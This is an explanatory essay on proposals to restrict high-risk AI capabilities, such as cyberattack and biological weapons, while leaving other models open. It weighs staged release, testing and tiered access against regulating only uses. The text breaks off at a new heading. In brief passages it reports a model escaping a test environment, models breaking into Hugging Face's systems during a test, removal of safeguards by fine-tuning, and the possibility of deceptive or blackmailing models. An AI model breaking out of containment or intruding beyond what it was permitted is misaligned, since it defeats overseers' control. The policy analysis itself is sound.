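# Fencing off high-risk AI capabilities while leaving the rest open, and the tradeoff between regulation and open release

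## What open release means and what a red zone would be

Some developers of artificial intelligence (AI) keep their models on their own computers and let people use them over the internet. Others release them openly by publishing the weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so that anyone can download the model and run it on their own machines. "Red zone" is an informal label for a middle course in which lawmakers or developers would mark off certain dangerous capabilities, or the models that have them, for caution or legal control and leave everything else free to build and publish.

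The difficulty is clearest in software, where a model that writes good code may also be able to find flaws in other people's code and work out how to break in through them. In August 2026, the Chinese company Z.ai had to decide whether to publish the weights of such a model, GLM-5.3. In its model card for *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai claims a 50 percent improvement over GLM-5.2 on the company's own coding benchmark, and more than double GLM-5.2's results on tests of exploitation (turning a flaw into a working attack). GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 percent on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai also said that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws in existing software, including some in the Linux kernel.

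Z.ai announced that it would hold the weights back for two weeks, gave selected security partners access in the meantime, and published the weights in late August. eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* quotes, by way of Reuters, a Concordia AI researcher who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. The delay allowed time for tests and for warnings to the owners of vulnerable software. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it would not be able to control how people modified or used the model.

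Even people who favour open models are unsure how that turned out. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Claude Mythos, a comparable Anthropic model, had leaked. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by that at the end of October but admitted he was nervous about it. He described an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. He also pointed out that an attacker would still have to get victims to such a site, so the flaw is one of several steps in an attack.

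### From hosted models to open source

Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, set out six levels of release: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, cloud or API access (where other programs send the model requests), downloadable, and fully open. The levels differ in what an outsider can do with the model. People often talk as if models were only open or closed, which Seger and colleagues (2023), in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, called a false dichotomy.

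| Form of release | Use | Inspect | Alter | Redistribute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Anyone the developer accepts as a customer | Outputs only | Not at all, or by fine-tuning through the developer's service | No |
| Limited access | Vetted people or organisations | Outputs, and more if the developer agrees | As the developer permits | No |
| Open weights | Anyone with the hardware | The weights, usually without training data or training code | Freely, in practice | Yes, in practice, whatever the licence allows |
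| Open source | Anyone, for any purpose | Weights, code and detailed information about the data | Freely, with the means to build an equivalent system | Yes |

Users reach a hosted model only through its developer's service. Every request passes through computers that the developer runs or rents, so the developer can filter requests and answers, keep records, cut off a customer, repair the model or withdraw it. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model (train it further on a small set of data to change its behaviour) without giving them the weights.

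Limited access works the same way but is open to fewer people. The policy literature calls one version of it structured access, which *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) summarises as controlled interfaces through which a developer can enforce its policies, monitor use and revoke access. In November 2026, OpenAI limited access to a model built to find and exploit security flaws. Only select customers doing authorised security work could use it at first, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. Staged release is a related practice in which a developer starts with a small group of users and widens it. Z.ai's delay amounted to a short staged release that ended in full publication.

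An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Users can run it without permission, inspect it, retrain it and share it. Much of the appeal is practical. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports the bank Revolut's claim that it cut coding costs by 90 percent when it moved 2,000 engineers to Chinese open-weight models. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, notes that people can also adapt open-weight models to minority languages or medical note-taking, and keep sensitive data on their own devices. However, nobody can yet analyse a model's weights as fully as software engineers can analyse source code, which they can read line by line.

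Open-source AI is a stricter term, and most models that people call open source do not meet it. The definition published by the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the definition of open-source software, requires that people be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it. The developer must supply the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. This matters for a red zone because a model whose licence forbids, say, cyberattacks cannot be used for any purpose and so is not open-source AI in this sense. Meta's Llama models fall outside the definition because their licence restricts use and Meta has not released the training code.

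### What changes when the weights are public

The dispute over a red zone is far more about open weights than about training data or code, because anyone who has the weights has a working model. Both sides accept that this has three consequences, but they disagree about how much those consequences matter.

Release cannot be undone. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which puts a real obstacle in the way of casual users, but a determined person can still get a copy from someone who kept or reposted one. Repairs suffer from the same problem, since the developer can issue a better version and nobody has to install it. Hosted models have plenty of holes too: the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards across many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The difference, as The Next Web's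 *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* puts it, is that a closed lab can patch its model. So the two possible mistakes are unequal. A developer that wrongly withholds weights can publish them next month, at the cost of a month's lost benefit, while a developer that wrongly publishes them has no second move. (Hosted weights can escape as well, by theft or leak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but doubted that AI data centres could withstand the best-resourced attackers.)

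Anyone who has a model's weights can also remove its safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring that developers use to stop it from helping with harm. Filters are usually separate programs on the developer's servers, so someone running a downloaded copy can leave them out. Developers train refusals into the weights, but further training on examples of the forbidden answers can undo them, and it costs far less than making the model did. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that users can also weaken a model's refusals by accident while fine-tuning it for something else. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn, in guidance covered by Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*, that such changes can weaken a model's protections while leaving its performance intact. Many users have neither the skill nor the motive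 to remove safeguards, so the concern is about the few who have both.

Finally, the developer cannot see how people use the copies. A downloaded model need not send any data back, which is why a hospital or a law firm might want one. The developer therefore has to learn of misuse from others, typically people who investigate attacks. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that in October 2026 researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Licence terms do little to make up for this. Özcan and colleagues note that Meta's licence prohibited military use, but Chinese military users allegedly took up its models anyway.

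Hosted models are not always safer than open ones. A developer that hosts a model but barely monitors it has the power to stop misuse and does not use it. Eighteen experts from AI companies, universities and civil society agreed on this, among other points, in *Beyond Open vs. Closed* (Bateman, Baer and colleagues, 2024), a joint paper published by the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute. They also wrote that they knew of no compelling evidence that a major company had released an open model that it clearly should not have. They expected a small number of models, mostly future ones, to need more caution, and thought the real debate was about "how to draw practical lines in specific cases". The models of 2024 were much weaker than GLM-5.3, so their finding about past releases is weak evidence about the releases of 2026, but their description of the debate has held up better.

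### What would go into the zone

The lines are hard to draw because most of the worrying capabilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both legitimate and harmful ends. For example, repairing a program and breaking into it both start with finding a flaw. Filters work from the wording of a request, which may not reveal its purpose. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate because the safeguards on American frontier models (those at or near the highest capability reached so far) had blocked its requests for help.

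Dual use also means a developer can enter a red zone without fully intending to. In its model card, Z.ai calls GLM-5.3's cyber capability "emergent" and says it grew faster than the company expected. Axios reports that Z.ai deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks in controlled environments. Both accounts can be true if Z.ai wanted a model that was good at finding flaws and got one that was better at exploiting them than it had planned.

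Proposals for a red zone usually name four areas:

- **Cyberattack**: finding exploitable flaws, writing the code that exploits them, and carrying an intrusion through.
- **Chemical and biological weapons**: help with designing, making or releasing toxic chemicals, pathogens or toxins. Policy documents often add radiological and nuclear weapons and abbreviate the whole group as CBRN.
- **Large-scale manipulation**: producing deceptive or persuasive messages in great numbers and fitting them to their targets, which draws on the same skill as advertising or a public health campaign.
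- **Loss of human control**: AI systems that come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to get it back.

Of the high-risk AI capabilities once only forecast, cyberattack is now the best documented. The evidence for biology is less direct. Several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, but they had not shown that the models would. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November 2026 that the cyber ability of models, "and soon the bio ability", would reach a point where real harm was possible.

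Unlike the other risks, loss of control can happen without a malicious user. For instance, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 broke out of a test environment at the UK government's AI Security Institute, though it did not attack other companies' websites. A law that punishes people for misusing AI would hardly apply to such a case.

### A use, a model or a group of people

A red-zone rule can restrict a use, a model, or the people who have access, and much confusion comes from treating these as the same thing.

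Restricting a use means forbidding an act, such as breaking into a hospital's computers, whatever tool the culprit uses. Many such laws already exist, and they don't stop anyone from publishing a model. But they mostly apply after the harm is done, and someone has to find the culprit first.

Restricting a model means setting conditions on publishing, selling or exporting any model that meets a certain description. In October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce proposed a rule that would ban the export of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Developers can also voluntarily restrict their own models. Alibaba released the latest version of its flagship Qwen model without the weights, and Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release. These restrictions take effect before any harm is done, but they also limit everyone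 who would have used the model well.

Restricting the group means leaving the model at full strength and choosing who may use it. Anthropic has limited its Mythos Preview model to selected organisations that do defensive security work. The developer usually chooses the users, but *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* proposes giving that job to regulators and sorting users by purpose. Either way, someone has to vet the applicants, and competent defenders who haven't been vetted don't get access.

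Publishing the weights removes the last of these options, because anyone can then get the model. Z.ai could choose who had GLM-5.3 until it published the weights. After that, the law could still punish harmful uses, but neither Z.ai nor any government could limit who had the model. Rules on the model still have some force after release, but only at what Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, calls "the right chokepoints". The release date is therefore a deadline for choosing between a use rule and a model rule for open-weight models, and hosted models have no such deadline.

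Three positions have formed around that choice.

1. **Restrict only what is dangerous.** Models with capabilities in the red zone should face caution or legal control while all others stay free to publish, as Anthropic argued in its reply to an open letter from the industry in July 2026.
2. **Keep release open and regulate uses.** Developers should stay free to publish weights and the law should pursue the people who do harm with them, a case associated with that letter, whose signatories, Cybernews reports, included Microsoft, Mistral AI and Palantir.
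3. **Restrict all of the most capable models.** Nobody can reliably tell in advance which abilities of a frontier model are dangerous or fence them off from the rest, so the whole model should stay under control.

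## The case for restricting only dangerous capabilities

Open-weight models vary widely in size and capability. Özcan and colleagues report that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in 2025, and that some of the ten most downloaded were about 400 times the size of others. A small model that summarises documents will not help anyone make a pathogen or shut down a power grid, so withholding it would hurt its users without making anyone safer.

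A few models at or near the frontier might have dangerous capabilities, and the case for releasing those openly is weaker because release cannot be undone. People who hold this position therefore want separate rules for those models. They also think that no one can tell from a model's openness or country of origin which rules it needs, but that tests of its capabilities might show this.

The benefits of sharing the harmless majority of models are hard to quantify. Özcan and colleagues found few studies of what open-weight models add to the economy and relied instead on related research, such as a 2024 estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2 percent to national GDPs in the long run. But the argument here assumes only that a harmless model is worth something to the people who use it.

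### Amodei's proposal

In July 2026, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model from Moonshot AI, came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration weighed action against open models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Dozens of companies signed Nvidia's open letter against restrictions, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), but Anthropic did not. On 27 July, the company published a post by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, setting out what he wanted instead.

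Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing power needed to run them and are useful to businesses, developers and researchers. He wrote that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models. He also thought that the ban under discussion, on American companies' use of Chinese models, would not reach people planning attacks, who are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

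His main fear was that an authoritarian government would overtake the United States in AI and use its lead for military superiority or repression. Open weights have little to do with that risk, and he thought the most dangerous model might be one a government secretly trained for its army. He proposed keeping advanced chips out of China and acting against large-scale distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another.

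Open weights matter more to Amodei's second fear, that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that a model will have serious alignment problems (it will pursue things its developers did not intend). He proposed mandatory tests for these risks before release. They would apply to all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. Amodei agreed with much of the industry letter, but not with its claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and help defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely, especially in biology, and wanted to settle the matter by testing.

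He left much unsettled, including what counts as "sufficiently capable", who would run the tests and what would happen to a model that failed. He said the testing would have to be global to work, so the Chinese government would have to agree to it. He thought it might agree, because China also has an interest in preventing biological weapons made with AI.

On 4 August, White House officials told AI companies that the US government's new voluntary testing programme would not cover Chinese open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. The programme invited American companies to submit their most advanced models for review, but excluded the Chinese models even though nobody could withdraw them after release. Tech Policy Press published an argument that they should be included because a company's duty to reduce foreseeable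 risks should not depend on its business decision to publish weights.

### Anthropic's commercial interest

Anthropic sells access to hosted models and, as of July 2026, had never released an open-weight one, so rules that slow down open models could help its business. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) cites David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, among the critics who warned of regulatory capture, in which safety rules could entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. Masnick's *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026) accuses the company of wanting to ban everything that makes open models good.

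Amodei replied in the post for Anthropic that banning American companies from using Chinese models would indeed protect American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal and he opposed the ban. He also pointed out that his tests would apply to closed models, including Anthropic's.

That answers the charge about a ban better than the charge about testing. A hosted model can pass a test with its filters and monitoring switched on, because they will still be there when customers use it, but an open-weight model has to be safe without them. The same test will therefore stop more open releases than closed ones, and an open-model developer whose model fails loses its usual way of distributing it. If open weights really are riskier, though, the heavier burden on them is due to that risk and would exist no matter who proposed the test.

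Anthropic's motives are hard to judge from its rivals' behaviour. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) noted that Google and OpenAI have the same business model and signed the letter, which suggests that the business model alone does not dictate the view. But they signed only after their absence had become a news story. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, said he thought many of the safety concerns were "very genuinely held" but that the companies were also commercially vulnerable. Both can be true, and the proposal has to be judged on whether the tests would work.

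### The argument from 2023

Most of Amodei's position was already in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, which Elizabeth Seger and colleagues wrote in 2023. They credited open-source software with thirty years of benefits and thought that open release had so far done more good than harm for most AI as well. But they argued that for some highly capable models that developers were likely to build soon, the risks of open release might outweigh the benefits. They were concerned about extreme risks, which they defined as significant physical harm or disruption to key functions of society, and they thought existing models had arguably not reached that point.

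Because anyone can fine-tune a published model, Seger and colleagues concluded that a risk assessment has to cover what someone could turn the model into, as well as the model the developer releases. That is much harder to test, and it means an open-weight model cannot pass just because it refuses dangerous requests.

People can also get many of the benefits of openness without developers releasing a model's weights. Seger and colleagues looked for safer ways to get three benefits that supporters claim for open release: outside evaluation, faster progress and wider control over AI. Developers could release models in stages, give researchers and auditors the kinds of access their work requires, and organise secure collaborations. Democratic oversight could give the public a say in how companies develop and govern AI.

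Seger and colleagues admitted that these alternatives have shortcomings, and some benefits are harder to replace than others. An auditor can do useful work through structured access, but it doesn't help a hospital that wants to keep patient records on its own computers or a startup that fears its supplier will cut it off. The developer also still decides who gets access, which many supporters of open models want to change.

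Seger and colleagues wrote that some models would be too risky to publish "at least initially". Developers could publish such a model later, as society became better at coping with it and safety methods improved. Seger and colleagues did not expect developers to do all this voluntarily, so they wanted governments to be ready to enforce safety measures through liability law, licensing or fines.

### One developer's tests

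Thinking Machines publishes the weights of its models, yet holds a view close to Amodei's. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company calls safe open-weight models "public goods" but rejects releasing weights indiscriminately. It also describes how it decided to publish two models, Inkling and Inkling-Small.

Thinking Machines first ran its own tests for harms including CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. It then gave four outside organisations early access to Inkling. Among them, FAR.AI looked for dangerous CBRN and cyber abilities, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. Finally, Thinking Machines fine-tuned versions of its own models to comply with harmful requests, as a malicious user might, and ran the dual-use tests again. These versions gave no new uplift (improvement over what people can do with the tools they already have) and remained comparable to open-weight models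 already in circulation. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

This is a test of marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what already exists. It makes sense for any single release, since withholding something people can easily get elsewhere protects nobody. It is less reassuring over many releases, because each one raises the baseline for the next, and several small additions can amount to a large one. The least careful developer then sets the standard for the others. OpenAI made a similar comparison before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in 2025. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object that the baseline for this comparison keeps changing. They note that within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests.

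For more capable models, Thinking Machines proposes to widen access in stages, starting with a limited group of users, then allowing monitored public access, and publishing the weights only if the evidence supports it. It would add a stage in which customers can fine-tune a model that stays on the company's servers. Thinking Machines sells such a service, so it has a commercial interest in this stage. It concedes that it has not yet worked out what evidence should justify each new stage or how to measure whether society is ready.

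### Tiers of release

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan et al., dated July 2025 and posted as a preprint in February 2026) proposes replacing such company-by-company judgements with a shared standard. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute would set the risk thresholds and testing methods, with help from specialists in fields like chemical weapons and critical infrastructure. Developers would assess each model against the standard before release. The options after assessment amount to four tiers, and the result would determine which one applied.

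1. **Open weights.** Anyone can download the model. Özcan and colleagues expect this to remain appropriate for most systems.
2. **Vetted downloads.** If a frontier model exceeds the safety thresholds but has clear scientific value, credentialed researchers can download the weights and nobody else can. The precedent is medical databases such as the UK Biobank, whose users must apply for access and keep the data secure.
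3. **Sandboxes.** Researchers and developers can experiment with a model in a controlled environment without ever getting the weights.
4. **No release.** If nobody can show how to release a model safely, its developer keeps it back from everyone.

The scheme would take the choice of threshold away from developers, who currently make it alone. To show why this matters, Özcan and colleagues compare two models from 2025. Anthropic had flagged its closed model Opus 4 as potentially carrying a high CBRN risk, while DeepSeek published the weights of R1, which scored higher on general benchmarks. The comparison is suggestive at best because, as they acknowledge, general benchmarks do not measure skill with pathogens and Anthropic had not disclosed its tests and thresholds. But it shows that two companies can treat similar models in opposite ways without breaking any rule.

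The vetted downloads look like the weakest tier. If a single researcher leaks the weights or is hacked, the restricted release becomes permanently public. Özcan and colleagues recognise that the medical analogy would need careful redesign before it worked for AI, and they hope that ways of tracing copies will improve. Sandboxes are safer because the weights stay where they are, but a sandboxed model is effectively a hosted model. Özcan and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of the bottom tier, that no form of openness might be safe for future models and most of the world would then lack access to them, but they think this might still be the safest course.

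### Antitrust protection in exchange for open releases

In October 2026, Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer proposed requiring companies to publish their models if they are safe. The Manhattan Institute, an American think tank, published the proposal as *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models*.

The scheme starts from a request by the leading American AI companies, which have asked Congress for a safe harbour that would shield them from liability when they work together on security threats. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". According to Lawfare, courts weigh most such agreements case by case, and the legality of cooperation involving unreleased models and private safety research is uncertain. Company lawyers are therefore reluctant to let researchers contact their counterparts at other companies about security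 problems, according to Just Security.

Under the proposal, Congress would grant the safe harbour and each company would choose whether to claim it. A company that did could cooperate with its rivals on safety and on preventing the theft and distillation of its models. In return, it would have to release capable open-weight versions of its models on a predictable schedule. Independent evaluators would first assess the risks of each version, and the company would release only those that passed. The public would get models somewhat below the frontier, while the company would withhold its most advanced models and any that failed the assessment.

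The Manhattan Institute presents restricting only dangerous capabilities mainly as a response to Chinese competition. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41 percent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5 percent for American ones. American companies release open models irregularly, so other developers cannot plan around them, and they hold back even their older models, partly for fear of distillation. If they released models regularly, any company with servers could host them, and competition would push the price of using them towards the cost of computing.

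The models would have to be strong enough to beat the Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to their makers' intellectual property. Gupta and colleagues admit that the range of models meeting all three conditions may be narrow, and their evidence suggests that it is shrinking. They cite the UK AI Security Institute's finding that the best open Chinese models are only four to seven months behind the closed frontier on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months in 2025. A model that beats them will be even closer to the frontier, where evaluators have the most reason to object. Evaluators who look only at marginal risk can pass a model that is no more dangerous than its Chinese rivals, but those who use a fixed limit may have to hold back an American model while a similar Chinese one is free to download.

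Companies also may not need the antitrust exemption that Congress would be offering. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, said that regulation combined with an antitrust exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that legitimate cooperation on safety needs no exemption because the law does not forbid it. If he is right, companies would have little reason to accept a duty to publish in return for one. An exemption would be worth more to companies that wanted to agree to slow down AI development, because such a deal could look like competitors restricting output, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns. But that exemption would have to be much broader than one for sharing information about attacks.

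### What the position has to assume

All of these schemes depend on testers being able to measure danger before release. Testers have to find the worst that a model can do, including after other people have fine-tuned it. For an open-weight model, their result has to remain reliable for as long as copies exist.

They also assume that dangerous abilities can be separated from useful ones. If a model cannot be excellent at writing software without also being excellent at breaking into it, a strict test will prevent the open release of every excellent coding model, and the position becomes a restriction on all of the most capable models. Amodei mentions research on modular training as a possible solution, and Thinking Machines hopes to leave specialised biological knowledge out of a model's training data, though the company calls that an open research question.

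The last assumption is that developers can keep withheld weights from leaking and that other developers won't publish something just as capable. Amodei proposes global testing, which no government has set up. Without it, a restriction in one country works only until someone elsewhere publishes an equivalent model, and its value depends on how many security flaws defenders can fix before then.

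## The case for open release and for regulating uses

People who would rather regulate uses than models generally accept that some models could be dangerous. But they argue that controlling models would do more harm than it prevented, because it would leave a general-purpose technology in the hands of a few companies and the governments that supervise them.

### The letter of July 2026

Much of the technology industry took this side in *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, the letter that Anthropic declined to sign. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, shared it on 24 July 2026, a week after Kimi K3 appeared. Its signatories wrote about American competitiveness, and Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, points out that the letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot.

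The companies behind Nvidia's letter asked the US government to help startups and researchers get computing power, to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions on open models". They defended distillation as an ordinary technique and wanted narrow legal remedies against companies that use it unlawfully.

On safety, they conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" but still opposed a ban. They argued that attackers will have advanced AI, so defenders need models of similar ability. Outsiders can examine an open model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards. Closed models can still be breached or misused, or can fail without anyone outside noticing. If everyone relies on a few closed models, each one becomes a single point of failure.

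The letter is vague about what the law should do. Its signatories favoured protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms" but listed no uses to forbid. They argued mainly against prohibition, which Amodei also opposes, and they praised rigorous evaluation. A company could sign the letter and still support mandatory tests before release, so the number of signatures is weak evidence of how much of the industry opposes a red zone.

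The first version of Nvidia's letter had 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Palantir, Mistral and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Google and OpenAI signed over the following weekend. By 3 August, more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Amazon and SpaceX. Axios called Anthropic the only frontier lab that had declined to sign.

Many of the signatories would profit from open models. Nvidia sells chips, and Hindustan Times' *Don’t close the doors on open-weight AI* notes that many small developers need chips everywhere, while a few closed labs need them in only a few places. Meta earns its money from advertising, so it can undercut rivals with free models without hurting its main business. Microsoft and Google sell access to AI models through their own services, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*.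 Andreessen Horowitz funds startups that would otherwise have to pay the closed labs' prices.

OpenAI's signature is harder to explain, since it mostly sells closed models. Its co-founder Greg Brockman told journalists on 23 July that "having more models is a good thing", according to Fortune (2026). But The Decoder cites a New York Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for restrictions on Chinese open models. If that is true, OpenAI's signature is poor evidence of the policies it wants.

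Companies that buy AI also objected to restrictions. Two days before Nvidia's letter, nearly 200 startups asked the Trump administration not to ban Chinese open-weight models, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights, open questions*. They argued that a ban would raise their costs and entrench a handful of American suppliers.

### Treating a model as a general tool

Matt Perault of Andreessen Horowitz makes the legal argument more fully than the letter does. *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (Perault, 2025) compares a model to a hammer. The law punishes people who attack someone with a hammer but has no special rules for making one. Similarly, American lawmakers regulated websites and browsers rather than the protocols that carry internet traffic. Laws against fraud, discrimination and deceptive trade already apply to people who use AI, so Perault would fund their enforcement, for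 example by training prosecutors. He thinks rules on development would mainly hurt startups, which can't afford dozens of lawyers.

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, went further in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that nobody can make a general-purpose model that is incapable of harm, just as nobody can make a computer that can't be used to send a blackmail threat. In his view, a law that requires a safe model therefore requires something impossible. He would regulate high-risk applications such as medicine, and make people disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure.

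A commentary in Fortune (2026) applies similar reasoning to tests before release, arguing that testers would have to foresee every task, tool and setting, including tools not yet invented. It proposes continuing to evaluate AI systems in the real world instead. This would suit hosted models better than open ones, whose developers can't monitor them.

Punishing harmful uses only works if the authorities can find the culprit and the threat of punishment deters people. Neither is likely when the attacker works for a foreign government, and someone prepared to start an epidemic may not be afraid of prison. Society can wait to act until someone misuses a hammer, because a hammer usually hurts one person at a time, but it may not be able to wait for an attack on a power grid. In June 2026, an executive order directed the US attorney general to prioritise computer crimes committed with AI, but prosecutors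 can still act only after a break-in has happened.

Howard's best answer is to protect the things an attacker would need or target. If someone could make a dangerous pathogen with a benchtop DNA printer, governments could secure the printers. He admitted this would be a big job but thought it much smaller and less invasive than controlling the world's computers. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) adds others who can stop an attack, such as banks that block payments and suppliers that control the ingredients of weapons.

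These measures can prevent harm without restricting any model. But they have to be in place before the model is released, and Amodei argued in his post for Anthropic that defending against an engineered virus would take years even in the best case. Howard thought AI could help find the infrastructure that needs protecting, because a model has to identify a weakness before it can exploit it. Finding a weakness is often much quicker than fixing it everywhere, though.

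Some harm has no malicious user to punish. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that a model could become deceptive during training, and that its users would probably not notice and might be its victims. Rules for users make little sense if the danger is that a model blackmails them. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test run by OpenAI itself, without any customer misusing them.

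Howard had written that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model causes no harm until someone uses it. He could still count OpenAI's test as a use, but then a law on uses would have to cover what developers do in their own laboratories before release, which is much of what he wanted to leave unregulated.

Ball and Ramakrishnan also doubt that regulating uses is the lighter option. They discuss a Texas bill, under consideration until March 2025, that would have required companies to assess any AI system that could materially affect someone's access to jobs, loans or other services. A company that advertised a job on social media might have needed an assessment, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

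Perault could fairly say that he never asked for such a law, because he wants to enforce existing laws. However, enforcement puts little burden on honest users partly because it happens only after someone does harm. Rules on use that apply before any harm have to cover far more people than rules for the few companies that build frontier models. American states have mostly not regulated those companies. ICLE, a law and economics research centre, reviewed state AI bills and found that most do not regulate how developers build AI systems.

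### Who controls the most powerful models

Howard's essay is the fullest early argument that restricting models would concentrate power. He began it as a critique of *Frontier AI Regulation*, a 2023 white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and possibly licences for their developers. Many of its authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

He starts from the claim that nobody can guarantee that a general model is safe. If regulators insist on safety anyway, they can only let the public use a restricted service, while people inside the company keep the full model. The company can use the full model to build the next one faster, so its advantage over the public grows.

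If AI becomes powerful enough, anyone who wants power will need a full model. Governments and large companies can train their own (Howard put the cost of GPT-4 at about $100 million), and criminals can steal one. Ambitious people can take jobs at the companies or on the licensing board, which he thought could become the most powerful group in the world. Ordinary people who obey the law would be left with the restricted service. Howard feared this gap would end in violence or subjugation, as large differences in power have before.

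He also argued that restrictions are a mistake however AI turns out. If progress stalls, existing liability law is enough. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, restrictions will leave a few people in control of it. But a model that could make its owners stronger than a state could also do terrible harm if anyone could download it. Howard replied that most people are not malicious and would be safer if they could all use the best AI to protect themselves, which is true only if defence can keep up with attack.

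Governments can abuse control over AI just as companies can, and people who worry about this got a clear example in June 2026. Days after Anthropic launched two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the US Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using them. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that the order covered even citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's foreign employees. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes how Anthropic disabled the models for everyone because it could not easily sort its users by nationality.

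The models were offline for nearly three weeks. According to Axios, the White House had flagged a security vulnerability and Anthropic disputed how serious it was. Fortune (2026) reports that when access returned, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) thought this episode made the July letter's worry about government limits reasonable. A company in an allied country that relied on Fable had no say in this. No order to the developer could have switched off an open-weight model running on that company's own computers.

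But a government that correctly judged a model dangerous would need the same power. Nobody could have switched off GLM-5.3 after August. The Fable order therefore supports making officials publish their evidence and defend it in court at least as strongly as it supports publishing weights.

A developer's control can also restrain a government. In February 2026, the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic after a dispute over whether it could use Claude for mass surveillance or autonomous weapons. Anthropic was able to have that dispute because it had kept its weights. A company that publishes them has little means of stopping any army from using its model. (A federal court granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction in the case, according to LawAI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*.)

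Supporters of open weights can answer that nobody should have to depend on a company's goodwill. The AI Frontiers essay calls a closed provider's promises about privacy and access "parchment guarantees". Someone who has the weights doesn't need those promises, but does need hardware that can run the model.

### Keeping open models at the frontier

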